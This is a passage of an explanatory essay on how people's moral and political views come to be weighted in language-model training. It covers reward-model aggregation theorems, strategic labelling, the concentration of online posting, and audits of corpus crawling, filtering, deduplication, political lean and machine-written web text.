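
Xiao and colleagues also show that training under the same assumption can fail two other requirements. One is that an answer that more than half the voters rank first should come first. The other is Pareto optimality, which requires *a* to score higher than *b* if everyone who compared them preferred *a*.

Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent developers have several people judge each pair and keep only the majority verdict. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many rivals it beats by majority. A wins under this rule, and would still win with only 51% support, whereas B wins if the developer trains on everyone's labels.

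### Reward models that can't fit every ranking

In a real reward model, the scores can't be set independently, because the same parameters determine all of them. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of its fixed numerical features. They assumed that each voter's ranking also comes from such a sum. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even when every voter supplies a complete ranking and every pair counts equally.

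The proof uses three answers and a near-copy of each. Two groups of voters rank the three originals in opposite orders, but everyone agrees that one of the copies is slightly better than its original. The weights that best handle the large disagreements put that copy below its original, and the penalty for such a small error is too low to justify changing the weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy showed that more flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Pareto optimality can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or when it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. They also showed that Pareto optimality holds for weighted sums in an idealised setting where the differences between compared answers are equally large and point evenly in all directions, although pairwise majority consistency can still fail there.

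These theorems show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The reward models behind current assistants are also far larger than the ones in the proofs, and developers often train the features along with the weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) tested a different way of fitting weighted sums on synthetic and real preference data. This method produced fewer violations of both requirements than Bradley–Terry fitting did, which suggests that violations also occur outside specially built examples. But perfect agreement is rare in a large group of labellers, so failures of Pareto optimality probably matter less for crowds than for the case Hollender and Kraiczy had in mind, where the "voters" are a handful of written principles.

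Majority preferences can form a circle that no set of scores can reproduce. If a third of people rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues found that a reward model able to draw finer distinctions between answers loses less information but runs into more of these circles. In their experiments on two pretrained text encoders and three datasets covering jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the overall fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail. They show that the same trade-off applies to direct preference optimization.

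### Near-identical answers

Candidate answers usually come from a language model, which tends to produce the same advice in many wordings. Under the Borda count, this can change the result. Suppose the model generates *m* versions of answer A, all telling the user to say the sweater is lovely, and labellers choose between any two of them at random. Each version then has a Borda score of 0.7 + 0.5*m*, while B has 1 + 0.4*m*. B leads with one or two versions of A, ties with three, and scores below every version with four or more.

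Each version of A gains half a win against every other version, while B gains only 0.4 of a win against each version of A. So the winner depends on how often the model suggested the white lie. Copying an essay in a corpus gives its author extra votes, whereas the copies here change the set of options and leave every labeller's opinion with the same weight.

Halpern and colleagues describe a formal version of this result by Ariel Procaccia and co-authors. A method is robust to near-copies if adding an answer very close to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and leaves all other scores nearly unchanged. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails this test. Procaccia and co-authors also prove that giving less weight to answers in crowded regions fixes the problem, provided that people's preferences change smoothly from one answer to the next. Someone still has to decide how to measure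 closeness, since two answers about lying can differ only by the word "not" and mean opposite things. Developers can easily merge exact duplicates, but the number of near-copies left in real comparison sets has to be measured.

### Labellers who vote strategically

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In the sweater example, the 60% who favour A could pretend to prefer C to B while answering the other comparisons truthfully. If more than a third of them do, B's score drops below 1.2 and A wins. A developer would find it hard to tell the false answer from a sincere taste for bluntness.

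Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* whether a better method could remove labellers' temptation to misreport. They call a method strategyproof if no labeller can expect to gain by misreporting. They assume that scores are weighted sums of known features, that the labellers represent the population, and that each gives the same number of labels. They found that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one, a single strategic labeller could in the worst case destroy almost all of the benefit to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cared about.

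Strategyproof methods can also perform badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method with *k* labellers delivers at most 1/*k* of the best achievable average benefit, which is 1% for 100 labellers. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two outcomes. Under further assumptions, a method based on medians is nearly strategyproof and still approaches the best result as labellers and data increase.

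All of this applies to labellers who want to steer the finished assistant and know enough about other people's views to do it. Members of a campaign group who signed up as labellers might fit that description. Someone paid by the task may care more about finishing quickly, which would distort the count in a different way.

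## Studies of who posts opinions online

Some people write far more than others about moral questions in public, which makes a count of text a less precise measure of people's views. If the prolific writers also hold different views from the rest, the count is biased too. Only data can show whether they do, and most of it comes from American social media, where researchers can match people's posts to their survey answers.

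Oswald, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *The Tip of the Iceberg*, reviewed research on the gap between producing and consuming political content. A small minority of very active users produce most of it, while the majority read without posting, and this pattern recurs across platforms, periods and cultures. According to Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, the reviewers warn that visible posts can mislead observers about what the majority thinks and how widely opinions vary. The review adds no measurements of its own, so its claims depend on the quality of the studies it covers. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, argue that a vocal few can also distort people's sense of social norms by making extreme behaviour look ordinary. They cite several striking percentages, whose meaning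 depends on what the original researchers counted.

### What the best-known percentages count

Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) found that 10% of users wrote 97% of political tweets. Pew followed 2,427 American adults with public Twitter accounts, recruited through a nationally representative panel, from June 2018 to June 2019. They posted about 1.1 million tweets, and a text classifier identified the 13% that mentioned national politics. Without survey weights, the effective number of voters behind those political tweets is at most about 258. The actual number is lower if some people in the top 10% tweeted much more than others, as they surely did.

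Pew counted a tweet as political if it mentioned national politicians, parties, institutions or acts such as voting. This definition included a reply wishing a member of Congress a happy birthday but excluded a tweet arguing that abortion is wrong, unless it also mentioned something on that list. The 97% figure therefore may not apply to tweets about moral questions, which could be more or less concentrated.

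The figures vary with the definitions used. Hughes (2019), *A small group of prolific users account for a majority of political tweets*, used the same data but looked at people who had tweeted at least ten times, with at least a quarter of their tweets about national politics. They were 6% of users and wrote 73% of the political tweets. VentureBeat's *Pew finds 69% of Twitter's most prolific users are Democrats* (2020) reported a later Pew study in which 10% of users wrote 92% of all tweets by American adults, political or not. As of July 2026, the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* attributed over 90% of political content online to 10% of users, without naming a country, platform or date.

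*How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* (Bestvater, 2024), another Pew study, found that among 869 American adults with TikTok accounts, the 25% who posted most made 98% of the group's public videos. These users had taken a survey in August 2023 and shared their account names. The count covered public videos on any subject that were still accessible on 7 November 2023. Only 40% of the users had any public videos, so much of the concentration reflects people who never post publicly. Among those who had posted, the median was six videos.

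*Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) reported that 1% of communities on the discussion site Reddit start 74% of conflicts. The study covered 36,000 communities between January 2014 and April 2017. It counted a conflict when a hostile post in one community linked to a post in another and drew an unusual number of the first community's members into the comments there. There were 1,809 conflicts, so even if each had come from a different community, about 95% of communities would have started none. The 74% figure describes conflicts between communities and doesn't show how many people write most of Reddit's text. Robertson and colleagues nevertheless present it as 74% of all online conflicts.

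They also write that 3% of active accounts are toxic and produce 33% of all content. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) traces these figures to an earlier study of 18 months of Reddit. In that study, an account counted as toxic if it had posted at least one comment that a classifier predicted 90% of people would find severely toxic. The 33% covers everything those accounts posted, toxic or not. When Lee and colleagues lowered the classifier's threshold from 90% to 50%, the share of toxic accounts rose from 3.1% to 33.1%.

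The definition also makes prolific accounts more likely to count as toxic. If every comment had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing the threshold, an account with 10 comments would have a 1% chance of counting as toxic, and one with 1,000 comments would have a 63% chance. Toxic accounts would then produce a disproportionate share of the content, even though prolific users were no ruder than anyone else.

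### Whether prolific posters hold different views

Pew's 2019 study is especially useful because it separates joining Twitter from tweeting about politics. It compared people's views of Donald Trump, then president, at each step:

| View of Trump | US public | Twitter users | Authors of political tweets, by share of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapprove | 48% | 55% | 72% |
| Strongly approve | 29% | 15% | 25% |
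| Everyone else | 23% | 30% | 3% |

Among people with strong views of Trump, disapprovers were about 62% of the public and 79% of Twitter users, and they wrote 74% of the political tweets. The tilt against Trump came from who used Twitter, and his strong supporters tweeted more about politics, which slightly reduced it. The larger distortion, shown in the bottom row, is that people without a strong view were almost a quarter of the public but wrote only 3% of the political tweets. Pew did not check what each tweet said about Trump, so these figures describe the opinions of the people tweeting, not the content of their tweets.

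Other measures also show that people who tweet often about politics are less moderate. Hughes found that 55% of the prolific political tweeters called themselves very liberal or very conservative, compared with 28% of people who tweeted but avoided politics. The prolific group was also more likely to rate members of the other party very coldly.

The overrepresented group can change with the subject, even on one platform. In the Pew data, people aged 18 to 29 wrote 20% of all tweets but only 4% of the political ones. People aged 50 and over wrote 29% of all tweets and 73% of the political ones. If moral topics vary in the same way, a count of posts about dating and a count of posts about capital punishment would give the most weight to different groups.

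The political balance of who posts can also change with time. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2025) compared two waves of the American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of political posts on Twitter exceeded Republican voters' share by about 45 percentage points. By 2024, on what was now X, Republican voters had a modest lead in posts, a swing of about 50 points. Democratic voters still slightly outnumbered Republican voters on the platform, but they posted far less often. These estimates are rough because Törnberg converted people's own reports of how often they posted into approximate numbers of posts.

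So a correction for political bias that worked on posts from 2020 could make posts from 2024 less representative. The link between posting and hostility between parties was more stable. In both years, people posted more about politics if their feelings towards the two parties were further apart.

Posting can be unequal without a visible political tilt. Bestvater found no significant difference between Democratic and Republican TikTok users in whether they had ever posted, and none by gender or education. But the study did not measure moral views, and even if equal shares of each party post, one party's users could post much more than the other's.

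### Posts and survey answers from the same people

Party affiliation is only a rough guide to moral opinion. infoDOCKET's *New Data From Pew Research on Adult Users of Twitter* (2019) summarises an earlier Pew survey in which Twitter users differed somewhat from the public on immigration, race and gender inequality, but little on other subjects. That comparison covers users' beliefs, which their posts may not reflect.

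Few studies directly compare posts with polls on moral questions. One of the closest, *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021), linked the tweets of 1,129 Americans to their own survey answers from 2020 and early 2021. The topics were Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines. Five of the researchers read the tweets and judged whether each tweet's author was for, against or neutral.

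In the surveys, 44% of respondents fell into the neutral group on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns, yet the annotators almost never confidently identified a tweet's author as neutral. The survey category was broad, since it included people who said they were somewhat likely or somewhat unlikely to get vaccinated. But a count of tweets would miss these mild opinions, which a poll records.

Timing explains part of the mismatch. Many of the surveys took place while people were still making up their minds, and most of the tweets came later, when vaccines had arrived or masks had become a partisan issue. But changes of mind can't explain all of it, because a person's tweet matched their survey answer less often than two of their survey answers matched each other over a similar interval.

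Even among people who took a side, about 30% of those whose tweets looked favourable to masks or vaccines had given the opposite answer in the survey. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary collection of tweets, because Joseph and colleagues deliberately sampled similar numbers of people from each side, although far more respondents favoured masks than opposed them. When tweets and survey answers disagreed, the tweets consistently looked more liberal. Joseph and colleagues suggest that Twitter's left-leaning user base may have affected which views people were willing to express there. If so, the posts would misrepresent opinion even after perfectly correcting for who was posting.

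All four subjects were American controversies during one unusual year. The gap between posts and polls might be smaller for a general question, such as whether white lies are wrong, because it has less to do with political party.

### Who stays silent

A Pew survey before the 2020 US election found that 70% of American social media users never or rarely posted about political and social issues, while 9% did so often. *The Twitter Electorate Isn't the Real Electors*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites these figures. Researchers can't learn from records of posts why the 70% hold back, because those records contain nothing from people who never post.

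In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) surveyed people before the discussion began. They admitted 520 Americans to six private Reddit communities and invited them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in the summer of 2024. Only 331 of them commented, writing 5,819 comments in total. Some wrote so much more than others that the 331 commenters were equivalent to only about 150 equally active ones, even though the communities were new and nobody had an established following.

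No demographic trait significantly predicted who stayed silent, leaving aside people who joined the study and then ignored it. Silent members were more likely to see the discussions as toxic, disrespectful and unconstructive. Among those who commented, seeing the discussion as toxic, being male and being interested in politics each predicted more comments. People may have formed these perceptions partly by taking part, so the study can't establish that toxicity caused either pattern.

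People who thought their own views were further from the group's also commented more. This runs against political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory, which holds that people keep quiet when they believe their opinion is unpopular. Dissenters might therefore supply more than their share of the text on a site where most members agree. However, the participants were mostly liberal and very interested in politics, and many of these discussions had little disagreement to measure.

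The researchers offered members of two communities $2 for each day on which they wrote a serious comment. Participation became more equal, but a clear gap remained. Reminders to stay civil had no detectable effect on participation. If even direct payment leaves most of the gap, posts on ordinary sites are unlikely to become representative on their own.

### What readers reward and what they infer

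Likes can add a bias of their own, even though liking a post takes less effort than writing one and so might seem to correct for silence. In *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of*, Heltzel and Laurin (2024) found that among 6,135 tweets by US senators, those dismissing political opponents got more likes and retweets than those engaging with them constructively. But when they asked 856 members of the broader public, people if anything preferred the constructive tweets. Motte found a similar pattern for offensive style, with politicians' toxic tweets receiving about 17% more likes than their other tweets after controlling for features such as the strength of the criticism.

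Heltzel and Laurin found support for two explanations of why politicians' dismissive tweets get more reactions. People who often react to politicians' tweets are an unrepresentative minority who prefer the dismissive ones. But the silent majority also admitted that they would reward dismissive posts more, despite disapproving of them. Getting more people to react would therefore fix only the first problem. These findings matter for counting moral views in training text if likes affect which posts people copy or which ones a developer keeps.

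Readers also tend to mistake a large amount of content for a large number of people. Lee and colleagues ran three studies with 1,090 Americans in total. In the first, they asked participants about the toxic Reddit accounts described above. On average, participants guessed that 38% of accounts had posted severely toxic comments and that these accounts produced 38% of all content. Under the strict definition, the correct figures were 3% and 33%, so participants were close on the volume of content but overestimated the share of accounts more than tenfold.

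The size of the overestimate depends on how "toxic" is defined. Across the three studies, the average guess was about 41%, only eight points above the share of toxic accounts at the loosest threshold. But in the second study, participants sorted example comments into toxic and non-toxic much as the strict classifier did, and still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted toxic ones, so a different idea of what counts as toxic seems unlikely to explain most of the overestimate.

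In the third study, a randomly chosen group learned the true figures. Its members then felt more positive and saw less moral decline among their fellow citizens than a control group did, but their general cynicism and trust in human nature did not change significantly. Misjudging who posts can therefore alter what people believe about others' morals. Some of them will write those beliefs down, which adds claims such as "nobody cares about honesty any more" to the text.

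According to Iyer, the first Oswald team also argues that people who keep seeing a stance presented as widely accepted may adopt it, in which case later posts would partly echo earlier ones. The University of Bath researchers describe a possible case in Britain. They traced discussion of mass deportations on X back to a handful of fringe far-right accounts in November 2024, and found that the idea then spread to better-known politicians and into mainstream debate. They caution against inferring cause and effect from social media data alone.

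### From platforms to training text

All of these studies observe platforms, and a pretraining corpus may contain few of the posts they counted. Its contents also depend on which platforms the developer includes and how many copies of each post survive filtering. Removing toxic pages might reduce the influence of some of the loudest users, while selecting popular posts might increase it.

Much of a corpus also comes from books, news and reference works, which represent a narrow group of writers for other reasons. Few people ever publish a book or write for a newspaper, and those who do usually need an editor or publisher to accept their work. Reference works depend on people with the time and inclination to write them, and their articles often summarise other people's opinions without endorsing them. Replacing social media posts with published writing would therefore give less weight to people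 who like to post and more to people whom editors choose, while still leaving out most of the public.

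## Audits of training text: sites, copies, filters and machine-written pages

Before a model learns from a blog post about white lies, a crawler has to find the post and it has to pass filters. A deduplication program may delete it as a copy. The developer then decides how many times to train the model on it. Each step can change how much the post counts. Most leading developers keep their corpora private, so the best measurements come from open corpora, some of which are several years old.

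### What the crawler reaches

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive that has copied large parts of the public web at regular intervals since the late 2000s. Its crawler finds pages by following links and gives priority to domains with many incoming links, so it is more likely to miss sites with few. It also can't collect text behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block it, which leaves out much of social media.

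In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ranked the domains in Common Crawl by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains that link to a site. In August 2026, the top 1% of domains supplied about 29% of the pages with a usable amount of text. The top 0.001%, which include WordPress.org, Yahoo and the Internet Archive, supplied 2.7%. These shares don't show how much the crawler's selection method adds to them, because large sites already have more pages to copy.

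An older audit, *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), counted the sources of several open corpora and found that concentration depends heavily on the developer. In C4, which Google built from a single 2019 crawl, the *New York Times* site supplied the most pages, but these were less than 0.05% of the total. In RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, more than 12% of the text came from one archive of scientific preprints, which the developers had added as a separate source.

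Site counts are also a poor measure of how many people's views the text contains, because a newspaper's domain may carry the views of hundreds of writers and a personal blog carries those of one.

### What filters keep

Raw web text is full of menus, adverts and gibberish, so developers filter it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how earlier developers did this. For GPT-2, OpenAI used only pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, a score based on other users' votes. For GPT-3, it filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained on those pages, Wikipedia and books. The tastes of Reddit's voters therefore affected which pages GPT-3 learned from, including pages that no Reddit user had seen.

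Simple rules can exclude people too. C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad words". A page debating whether a slur is ever acceptable will probably contain the slur, so this rule would tend to remove both sides of the debate. They also dropped every line that didn't end in punctuation. When Penedo and colleagues tried the punctuation rule on one crawl, it removed about 30% of the tokens (the words and word pieces that models read) and improved the model's score on a test of common sense more than any other single rule did. Developers who care about test scores therefore have a good reason to use such a rule, even though it removes comments by people who don't use full stops.

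Newer filters use a model to judge quality. Penedo and colleagues built a 15-trillion-token corpus called FineWeb, then used a classifier to pick out 1.3 trillion tokens of highly educational text. Models trained on this smaller set did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes a similar step for an open model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The filter combined a small model's assessment of each page with a score for features such as headings, lists and tables. It selected about 22% of the web pages, which were on average more than twice as long as the rest.

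None of these tests measured whose moral views the filters removed. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite work by Suchin Gururangan and co-authors as evidence that developers' values enter a model through how they define quality. A filter changes a moral view's share of the text only if pages expressing that view pass at a different rate from pages expressing its rival. That seems likely on many questions. For example, a one-line post calling lying a sin is less likely to pass than a long essay with headings that defends white lies.

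### How many copies remain

The amount of copying varies greatly between corpora. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in The Pile, a corpus from 2020, were exact duplicates of another document, mainly because its developers had deliberately repeated some sources. In RedPajama the figure was about 50%. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), an earlier audit by Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, also looked for near-copies, which made up 3% of C4, nearly 14% of a corpus of news articles and 0.4% of English Wikipedia.

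Most of the heavily copied text has little to do with morality. One 61-word passage of advice about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in C4, and a notice telling users to register before logging in occurred 1.8 million times in the OSCAR corpus. News matters more for counting opinions, because several sites often publish the same article. If 40 sites publish a columnist's article about white lies, that columnist's view could be counted 40 times.

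Developers now remove most duplicate text. The K2 Team started with 48.8 billion filtered documents and cut them to 40.2 billion by deleting exact copies. Removing near-copies left about 6.4 billion web documents. Many of the deleted documents were probably the same page captured on different dates, since the team combined 99 crawls.

Penedo and colleagues explain how their program recognises a near-copy. It breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity *s* of two pages is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either page. Comparing every pair of pages directly would take too long, so the program makes 14 short fingerprints of each page, each from 8 numbers, and treats two pages as duplicates if any fingerprint matches. The probability of a match is

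1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

This is about 92% when *s* is 0.8, 77% when it is 0.75 and 5% when it is 0.5. The program clusters matching pages and keeps one page at random from each cluster.

Suppose a blogger reposts a 1,000-word essay in defence of white lies and adds 100 words explaining why the essay is wrong. The two pages share 996 of 1,096 sequences, so *s* is 0.91 and the program is almost certain to match them. If it keeps the original, it removes the blogger's objection. If the blogger had written 1,000 words of objection, *s* would be about 0.5 and the program would usually keep both pages.

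Thorough deduplication does not always improve a corpus. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls, which cut up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls but barely improved the resulting models. In one crawl from 2013, the removed text was better training material than the text they kept, which had more adverts and lists of keywords. So they deduplicated each crawl separately. A page that stays online unchanged can therefore appear in FineWeb up to 96 times, while a post deleted after a month may appear once.

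### One vote per document

Even perfect deduplication would count each document once rather than each person once. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, deleting the 5,000 copies of the essay would return the share of posts condemning the act to 67%, still far above the 40% of people who condemned it. The prolific critics' posts all differ from one another, so a program that looks for copies would keep them all.

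Deduplication can also remove deliberate expressions of agreement. If 1,000 people post the text of an open letter because they agree with it, a program that keeps one copy reduces 1,000 endorsements to one. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues justify deleting long identical passages by pointing out that people rarely express an idea in exactly the same words unless one copied the other or both quoted the same source. This is a good argument about who composed the words, but a count of opinion depends on whether the people who posted them agreed with them.

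Repeated short statements may not be copies, because two people can each write "lying is wrong" without having read the other. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Tencent measured how much repetition remains after a developer has removed near-identical documents. Sentences that occurred more than once still made up 57% of the text they analysed, and those that occurred more than 20 times made up 17%. The most repeated text was mainly page templates, licence notices and adverts, while text with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping more copies of short or rare passages, partly because short ones may have independent authors.

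They also show that a common shortcut can penalise popularity. Some developers split a corpus into *N* parts, search each part separately and delete every copy of a long passage that occurs more than once in the same part. If *C* copies fall into the parts at random, the expected number that survive is

*C*(1 − 1/*N*)ᶜ⁻¹

where the exponent is *C* − 1. With 20 parts, an open letter that 20 people posted would keep 7 or 8 of its copies on average. One that 100 people posted would keep fewer than one, so the more popular letter would end up with less weight.

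### Sources that developers repeat

After removing accidental copies, developers often repeat the documents they value. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues at the software company Salesforce (2025) report in the *xGen-small Technical Report* that common methods give a document a weight that grows roughly with the logarithm of its number of copies. An essay with 5,000 copies might then count about ten times as much as an essay with one. They record how many crawls and domains each document appeared in, and use the number of copies as one sign of quality. They say their own tests support this, although formal evidence is limited. The K2 Team also repeated documents according to how many duplicates they originally had. In both cases, repeating documents restores some of the influence that widely copied text lost in deduplication.

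A quality filter can also give favoured pages more weight by causing them to be repeated. The K2 Team's list of sources includes general web text, the 22% of it that passed their quality filter, and pages from that 22% with questions and answers added. A page that passed the filter can therefore occur in three sources, while a page that failed can occur only in the first. Suppose that 500 pages condemn white lies and 500 defend them, and that 30% of the first group pass the filter but only 14% of the second. If training uses each source once, it includes condemning pages 800 times and defending pages 640 times. The even split becomes 56 to 44, although the filter removed nothing from the general web text.

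Some sources on the list represent unusual groups of people. Before any repetition, the corpus has 544 million words of philosophy papers, nearly as many as the 658 million from Hacker News, a technology forum. It also has almost 2 billion words, about three times the Hacker News total, from public-domain books dated 1919 or earlier, whose authors must almost all be dead.

A small language model from the French company Mistral wrote the questions and answers specifically for pretraining, and the K2 Team appended them to the pages on which they were based. The combined set has about 950 billion words, compared with 695 billion for the filtered pages alone, which suggests that the Mistral model wrote about 250 billion words. Another model checked 8,000 of the documents and judged that the pages supported over 95% of the questions and answers.

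Even accurate answers can affect how much each moral view counts. If a page argues that white lies are harmless, a faithful answer repeats the claim and gives its author's view extra weight. The answer may also drop the words "I think", so that one person's opinion reads like a fact. The K2 Team used synthetic text cautiously at this stage and added more of it later in training.

### Political leaning in open corpora

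In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues directly counted political opinions in the training text of three open models whose pretraining corpora don't overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew 500,000 documents at random from Olmo 3's main corpus, Dolma 3, and 200,000 from each of the other pretraining corpora. They also sampled the example answers used in Olmo 3's post-training and took all of its preference data. They left out code, mathematics and non-English text.

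Two language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one of the labels was neutral, the document received the other label. If one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, the document received the stronger model's label.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
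| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance. Classifier errors are a more serious concern. On 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 documents from Dolma with a clear lean, it found 81% and 89%. It missed a larger share of left-leaning documents in both tests, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher. Adjusting only for the missed documents would raise Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to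 between about 1.9 and 2.3.

Neutral documents that the classifier mislabelled as political could shift the ratio in either direction. On a test set of news articles, its left-leaning labels were correct 83% of the time and its right-leaning labels 80% of the time. But political articles were common in that test, whereas about 94% of Dolma 3 is neutral. If the classifier labelled 1% of those neutral documents left-leaning, these errors would make up about a quarter of all the documents it labelled left-leaning in Dolma 3.

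Ceron and colleagues also found that 80% to 86% of documents from well-known American news outlets came from outlets they classed as left-leaning. This agrees with the main result but adds little to it, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) were in that class.

Refusals may explain the high ratios in post-training data. One frequent topic in those datasets has "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect" among its most typical words, and many of the documents on it are probably answers in which an assistant declines an offensive request. A classifier for partisan language could easily label such an answer left-leaning, even if the answer takes no position on tax or immigration.

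### What eight policy issues can show

Ceron and colleagues counted the documents for and against eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state, stronger environmental protection and tighter limits on migration, to compare the corpora with the models. A dataset's stance on a policy was the number of supporting documents minus the number opposing it, divided by their sum. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a stance of +0.59. A language model labelled each document as supporting a policy, opposing it or taking no stance. On a test set of 200 documents, its labels were right about 78% of the time, averaged over the three labels and the eight policies, and it did worst on law and order.

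They then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. Each statement had six wordings, each wording went into 12 prompts, and the models answered every prompt 30 times, which makes 2,160 answers per statement.

Across seven pairs of a model and a dataset, the correlation between the two sets of stances averaged 0.88. Five pairs involve Olmo 3 at different stages of training, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88. Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer, had a correlation of 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93.

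Each of these correlations rests on only eight policies, four usually supported by the left and four by the right. Suppose that a corpus and a model both lean left, with stances that average +0.4 on the first four policies and −0.4 on the other four, and vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.15. The correlation would be about 0.88 even if the variations in the corpus were unrelated to those in the model. So the published figure could mean little more than that the corpora and the models both lean left.

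The stances in the corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between corpora. Falcon 2's answers would probably match Dolma 3 almost as well as they match Falcon 2's own training text, so it is hard to attribute them to a particular corpus. A high correlation also does not mean that the model copies proportions. If, on each issue, 60% of documents took one side and the model always took that side, the correlation could still be close to 1. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not establish cause and effect.

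The left-to-right ratios don't show that the corpora depart from public opinion either. A ratio of 1.77 means that 64% of the documents with a lean were left-leaning. Whether that is too many depends on how many people hold left-leaning views on the same subjects, and the study includes no poll for comparison. It isn't obvious whether such a poll should cover Americans, everyone who writes in English or everyone who uses the model. An even balance of documents, which Ceron and colleagues don't argue for, would also be wrong if the public were not evenly divided.

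Political audits cover only some moral questions. A study by Shanshan Xu and co-authors comes closer to a count of moral views. It searched training text for documents related to 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects including abortion. Elazar and colleagues counted duplicates, websites, toxic language and private data. None of these audits estimates how many documents express the view that white lies are wrong, or how many different people wrote them. Such an audit would be harder than a political one, because people express moral views in reviews, family stories and wedding advice, which a search based on a list of policies would miss.

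### How much of the web machines write

Visokay and colleagues examined 5.1 million pages from 71 web crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that a language model had generated or edited text on about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026. The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

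Programs that detect machine-written text make many mistakes, and Visokay and colleagues corrected for them. Hardly any web text before 2022 came from language models, so they treated almost all flags on pages from that period as false. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They used collections of known machine-written text to estimate how often the detector missed such text. It caught about 72% of English text written entirely by a model.

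A simplified version of the correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the detector flagged 25% of English-only pages, the true share would be about 30%. If it flagged 35% of mixed-language pages, the true share would be only about 15%. The full model makes separate estimates for different kinds of page and adds a second detector for pages containing English.

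The published range for the main estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow, because it depends on a detection rate measured partly on text from 2023 models. Nobody knows the exact rate for current models. A detection rate of 90% instead of 72% would lower the English estimates by about a fifth. The second detector did little better than chance on ordinary web pages, so the result relies mostly on the first. In other languages, the first detector caught only 36% of known examples, all of which came from one collection.

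The share of pages with machine-written text ranged from 11.6% on the most central sites to 27.5% on the least central, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. Differences in language, length and type of domain explain almost none of this gap. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was almost twice as high on English-only pages as on pages with no English.

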